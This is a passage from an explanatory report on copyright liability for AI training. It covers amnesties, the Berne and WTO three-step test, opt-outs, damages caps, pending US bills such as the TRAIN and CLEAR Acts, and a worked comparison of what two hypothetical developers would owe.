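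An amnesty would also favour established companies over newcomers, who would have to pay for text that their competitors had used for free. Developers could extend the amnesty by building new models on top of the ones it covers. Copyright owners might challenge it in court. Eminem's publisher argued that the 2018 law had unconstitutionally taken its property by cancelling claims it already held.

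### The treaty test

International treaties limit how lenient any country can be. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, a country can allow copying without the owner's consent only if the exception meets three conditions. A 1994 World Trade Organization agreement applies much the same test to the other rights in copyright.

1. The exception is limited to "certain special cases".
2. It does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work.
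3. It does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

In 2000, a WTO panel applied the test to an American rule that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. It held that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow, and must not compete with the ways owners normally earn money from their works. The rule failed the test, partly because it covered about 70 percent of eating and drinking places.

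By that standard, a full exemption for commercial training looks vulnerable. It would cover a whole industry's use of nearly every kind of text, including news archives that publishers already license for training. An exception for web pages whose owners have no way to sell a licence would be easier to defend. Requiring payment helps an exception meet the third condition. The diplomats who drafted the test in 1967 thought, for example, that it might be acceptable for businesses to make large numbers of photocopies if they paid fair compensation.

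Opt-outs raise another difficulty because the Berne Convention also forbids countries from making copyright depend on formalities. Rightsholders can argue that having to post a machine-readable objection is a formality. Defenders of opt-outs reply that the author has her copyright either way and that the opt-out affects only the scope of one exception. No international tribunal has settled this.

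Caps and lower awards are much easier to reconcile with the treaties. Countries have to make compensation available for knowing infringement, but they don't have to offer statutory damages. A cap would probably comply if owners could still prove and recover their actual losses.

The test is weakly enforced. Only governments can bring a WTO complaint, so an author can't use the test to overturn an American exemption. After losing a dispute over its music rule in 2000, the United States paid $3.3 million to settle about three years of the dispute and kept the rule.

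### The bills before Congress

None of the federal bills that the Congressional Research Service listed in November 2026 would reduce what developers owe. The COPIED Media Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act and a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would create civil liability for training on some or all copyrighted works. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that Blackburn's draft generally follows the administration's priorities but differs from the White House framework on copyright.

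Two other bills concern disclosure. Under the TRAIN Act, an owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work could demand its training records. A developer that ignored the demand would be presumed to have copied the work unless it proved otherwise, according to the Office of Senator Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025). Under the CLEAR Act, developers would have to report the copyrighted works in their training data 30 days before a commercial release. IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026) adds that owners could sue a developer that failed to file a report. Neither bill had got past the committee stage when JD Supra's *Prompting Protection* compared them.

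All these bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, lists options for the next Congress, including voluntary, collective and compulsory licensing, opt-outs, and leaving the matter to the courts. The disclosure bills could matter even to a lenient Congress, since a safe harbour or an amnesty can work only if developers keep good records of what they copied.

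### What two developers would owe

The two developers from the million-book example show how much the choice matters. One ran a filter and missed 4,000 protected books, and the other copied all 400,000. Suppose every protected book qualifies for statutory damages, every owner claims, and a jury would otherwise award $3,000 per book. The table applies four forms of leniency to both developers. The $100 million cap and the $50 fee per book under the safe harbour and the compulsory licence are invented.

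| Rule | Developer that sorted | Developer that did not | Saved by sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | $12 million | $1.2 billion | $1.188 billion |
| Award lowered to $750 per book | $3 million | $300 million | $297 million |
| Cap of $100 million | $12 million | $100 million | $88 million |
| Safe harbour | $200,000 | $1.2 billion | $1.1998 billion |
| Compulsory licence | $200,000 | $20 million | $19.8 million |

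The cap would cut $1.1 billion from what the developer that didn't sort its text owes, but it wouldn't help the one that did. The safe harbour would help only the developer that sorted. Lowering the award would reduce both totals in proportion, but a jury could apply the low figure only to the careful developer, which would then owe $3 million while the other owed $1.2 billion. Under a full exemption, neither would owe anything.

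Under the compulsory licence, the $20 million is a price, not a penalty. It buys the second developer lawful use of 400,000 protected books, nearly all of which the first has given up. A developer to whom those books are worth more than $50 each should skip the filter and pay. This serves the aim of having developers use the books and pay for them, but works against the aim of protecting authors who don't want to take part. If the royalty were based on revenue, two developers with equal sales would owe the same whether or not they had sorted their books.

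The rules also change how much care is worth taking. Without leniency, spending $2.5 million on human checks of the filtered books could save up to $12 million in damages. Under the safe harbour, the same checks could save at most $200,000, so a developer would pay for them only if the listed duties required it.

The results depend on the fee and the filter. At the HarperCollins price of $5,000 per book, the developer that sorted would owe $20 million under the compulsory licence, more than it would owe without leniency. If the filter caught only 90 percent of the protected books, that developer would miss 40,000 and owe $120 million without leniency, and the cap would then help it too. Owners who had not registered their protected books in time could not claim statutory damages for them, but might still earn a fee under a licence.

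The most important assumption is that the developer that sorted its million books got them lawfully. If it downloaded them from a shadow library and then ran its filter, it copied all 400,000 protected books before discarding most of them. Under Judge Alsup's approach to pirated downloads, it could owe $1.2 billion, the same as the developer that never sorted. To avoid that, it would have to filter the library's catalogue before downloading anything, or get its books somewhere else.
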